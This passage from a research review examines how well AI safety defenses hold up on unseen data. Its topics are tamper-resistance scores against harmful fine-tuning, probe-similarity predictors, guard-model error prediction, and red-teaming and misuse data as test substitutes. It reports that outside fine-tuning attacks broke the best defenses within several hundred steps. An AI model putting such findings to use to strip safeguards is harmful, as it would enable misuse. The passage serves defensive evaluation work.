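The highest score, 0.358, went to Phi-3-mini, which has no special defense against fine-tuning. TRI measures the whole model, so the effect of a defense is the difference between the same model's scores with and without it. The study doesn't quite provide this comparison, because the defended Llama 3 (0.321) and the undefended Llama 3.1 (0.316) are different base models. Changing the batch size alone also moved a score by 0.022, which is more than the difference between those two models.

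The attacks used four kinds of training data, and the models ranked similarly on all of them. But all four involved biology, and some of the data was not independent of the defenses. One dataset came from TAR's developers. Another, labeled out-of-distribution in the study, is the standard WMDP forget set.

### Predicting the gap from similarity

If a cheap comparison of two datasets could predict the gap, developers could skip many of these tests. The best evidence for this comes from activation probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares a probe w, trained on the original data, with a probe v, trained on the new data:

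similarity = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

Mahalanobis cosine similarity weights directions by Σ, the covariance of the model's internal states on the new data, so directions in which those states hardly vary count for little. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes for truthfulness transferred, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) found that it explained at least 93% with other models and on tasks such as classifying gender.

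None of those datasets concerned harmful requests. The bigger problem is that training v requires labeled examples of the new data, and a defender who has those can test w on them instead. Ying and colleagues suggest that an unsupervised method of finding v might remove the need for labels, but they haven't shown that it works.

Comparing the texts themselves needs no labels, but the evidence for it is weaker. A 2021 review, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, found only one study that had tried to measure the similarity of its datasets. In the cyberbullying study, three datasets resembled one another, but classifiers trained on one sometimes did very well on another and sometimes had an AUC in the high 0.6s. Kumar, Smith and Yadav found that safety training can also transfer between very different datasets. In fine-tuning attacks, similarity may even be a bad sign, since *Why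 LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* links it to weaker safeguards. For now, similarity is more useful for choosing varied test sets than for predicting results.

Another approach is to predict the errors directly. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) consider companies that have promised not to let staff read customers' prompts. They had GPT-5.4 predict whether a guard model's decisions were correct, using labeled examples from other datasets. For one guard model, GPT-5.4's predictions were right 84% of the time on average, compared with 58% for assuming that every decision was correct. For Qwen3Guard, the best version gained 11 points on average but improved on that assumption for only 6 of 13 datasets.

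With only two labels, predicting whether a decision is correct means classifying the prompt again, so much of the gain may come from using a stronger classifier. That classifier can also have a transfer gap. When privacy rules also kept the text from the machine, so that it had only a scrambled representation of each prompt, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.5 to +3.1 points.

### Substitutes for the attacker's data

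Most studies use another public dataset as the "attacker's data", so their results are weak evidence about an attacker whose data resembles neither that dataset nor the one used to train the defense. Three substitutes are better, but each costs more or is harder for outsiders to check.

| Substitute | Realism | Cost | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another public dataset | Unknown, often low | Very low | None, so anyone can repeat the test, or train on it |
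| Private set written by experts | Good on subject matter, less certain on attackers' style | High at first, then low | The owner must keep it private |
| Outside red-teamers | High for attackers who adapt | High every time | The developer often controls what they publish |
| Misuse detected later | Highest, but only for attackers who got caught | Low for a company with good records | Very high, because the data includes users' conversations |

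Private expert-written sets are best for comparing versions of a defense, since the same questions can test every version. They are expensive to make. WMDP's questions, for example, cost about $50 each. An independent evaluator could hold such a set, so that developers can't train on it and outsiders don't have to rely on the developers' word.

Red-teamers are the only substitute in the table that responds to the defense, so they are the best guide to the gap an attacker could deliberately find. Their results can differ greatly from a developer's. Casper and colleagues write that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning examples, but that the best defenses have lasted only several hundred training steps in outside tests. They know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning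 before release.

A company can use detected misuse to measure the gap by freezing a defense on a given date and testing it on attacks that come to light afterward. It has to learn of those attacks from a source other than the defense, such as a police report or a tip from another company. It can replay the attacks against an undefended model to get a baseline. An auditor with access to the records could publish the four rates without releasing any conversations.

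Researchers without access to such records can still improve on AdvBench. Beyer and colleagues suggest searching public chat logs such as WildChat for people who were really seeking harmful information. Such a test would include only users who agreed to share their conversations, and few serious criminals are likely to be among them.
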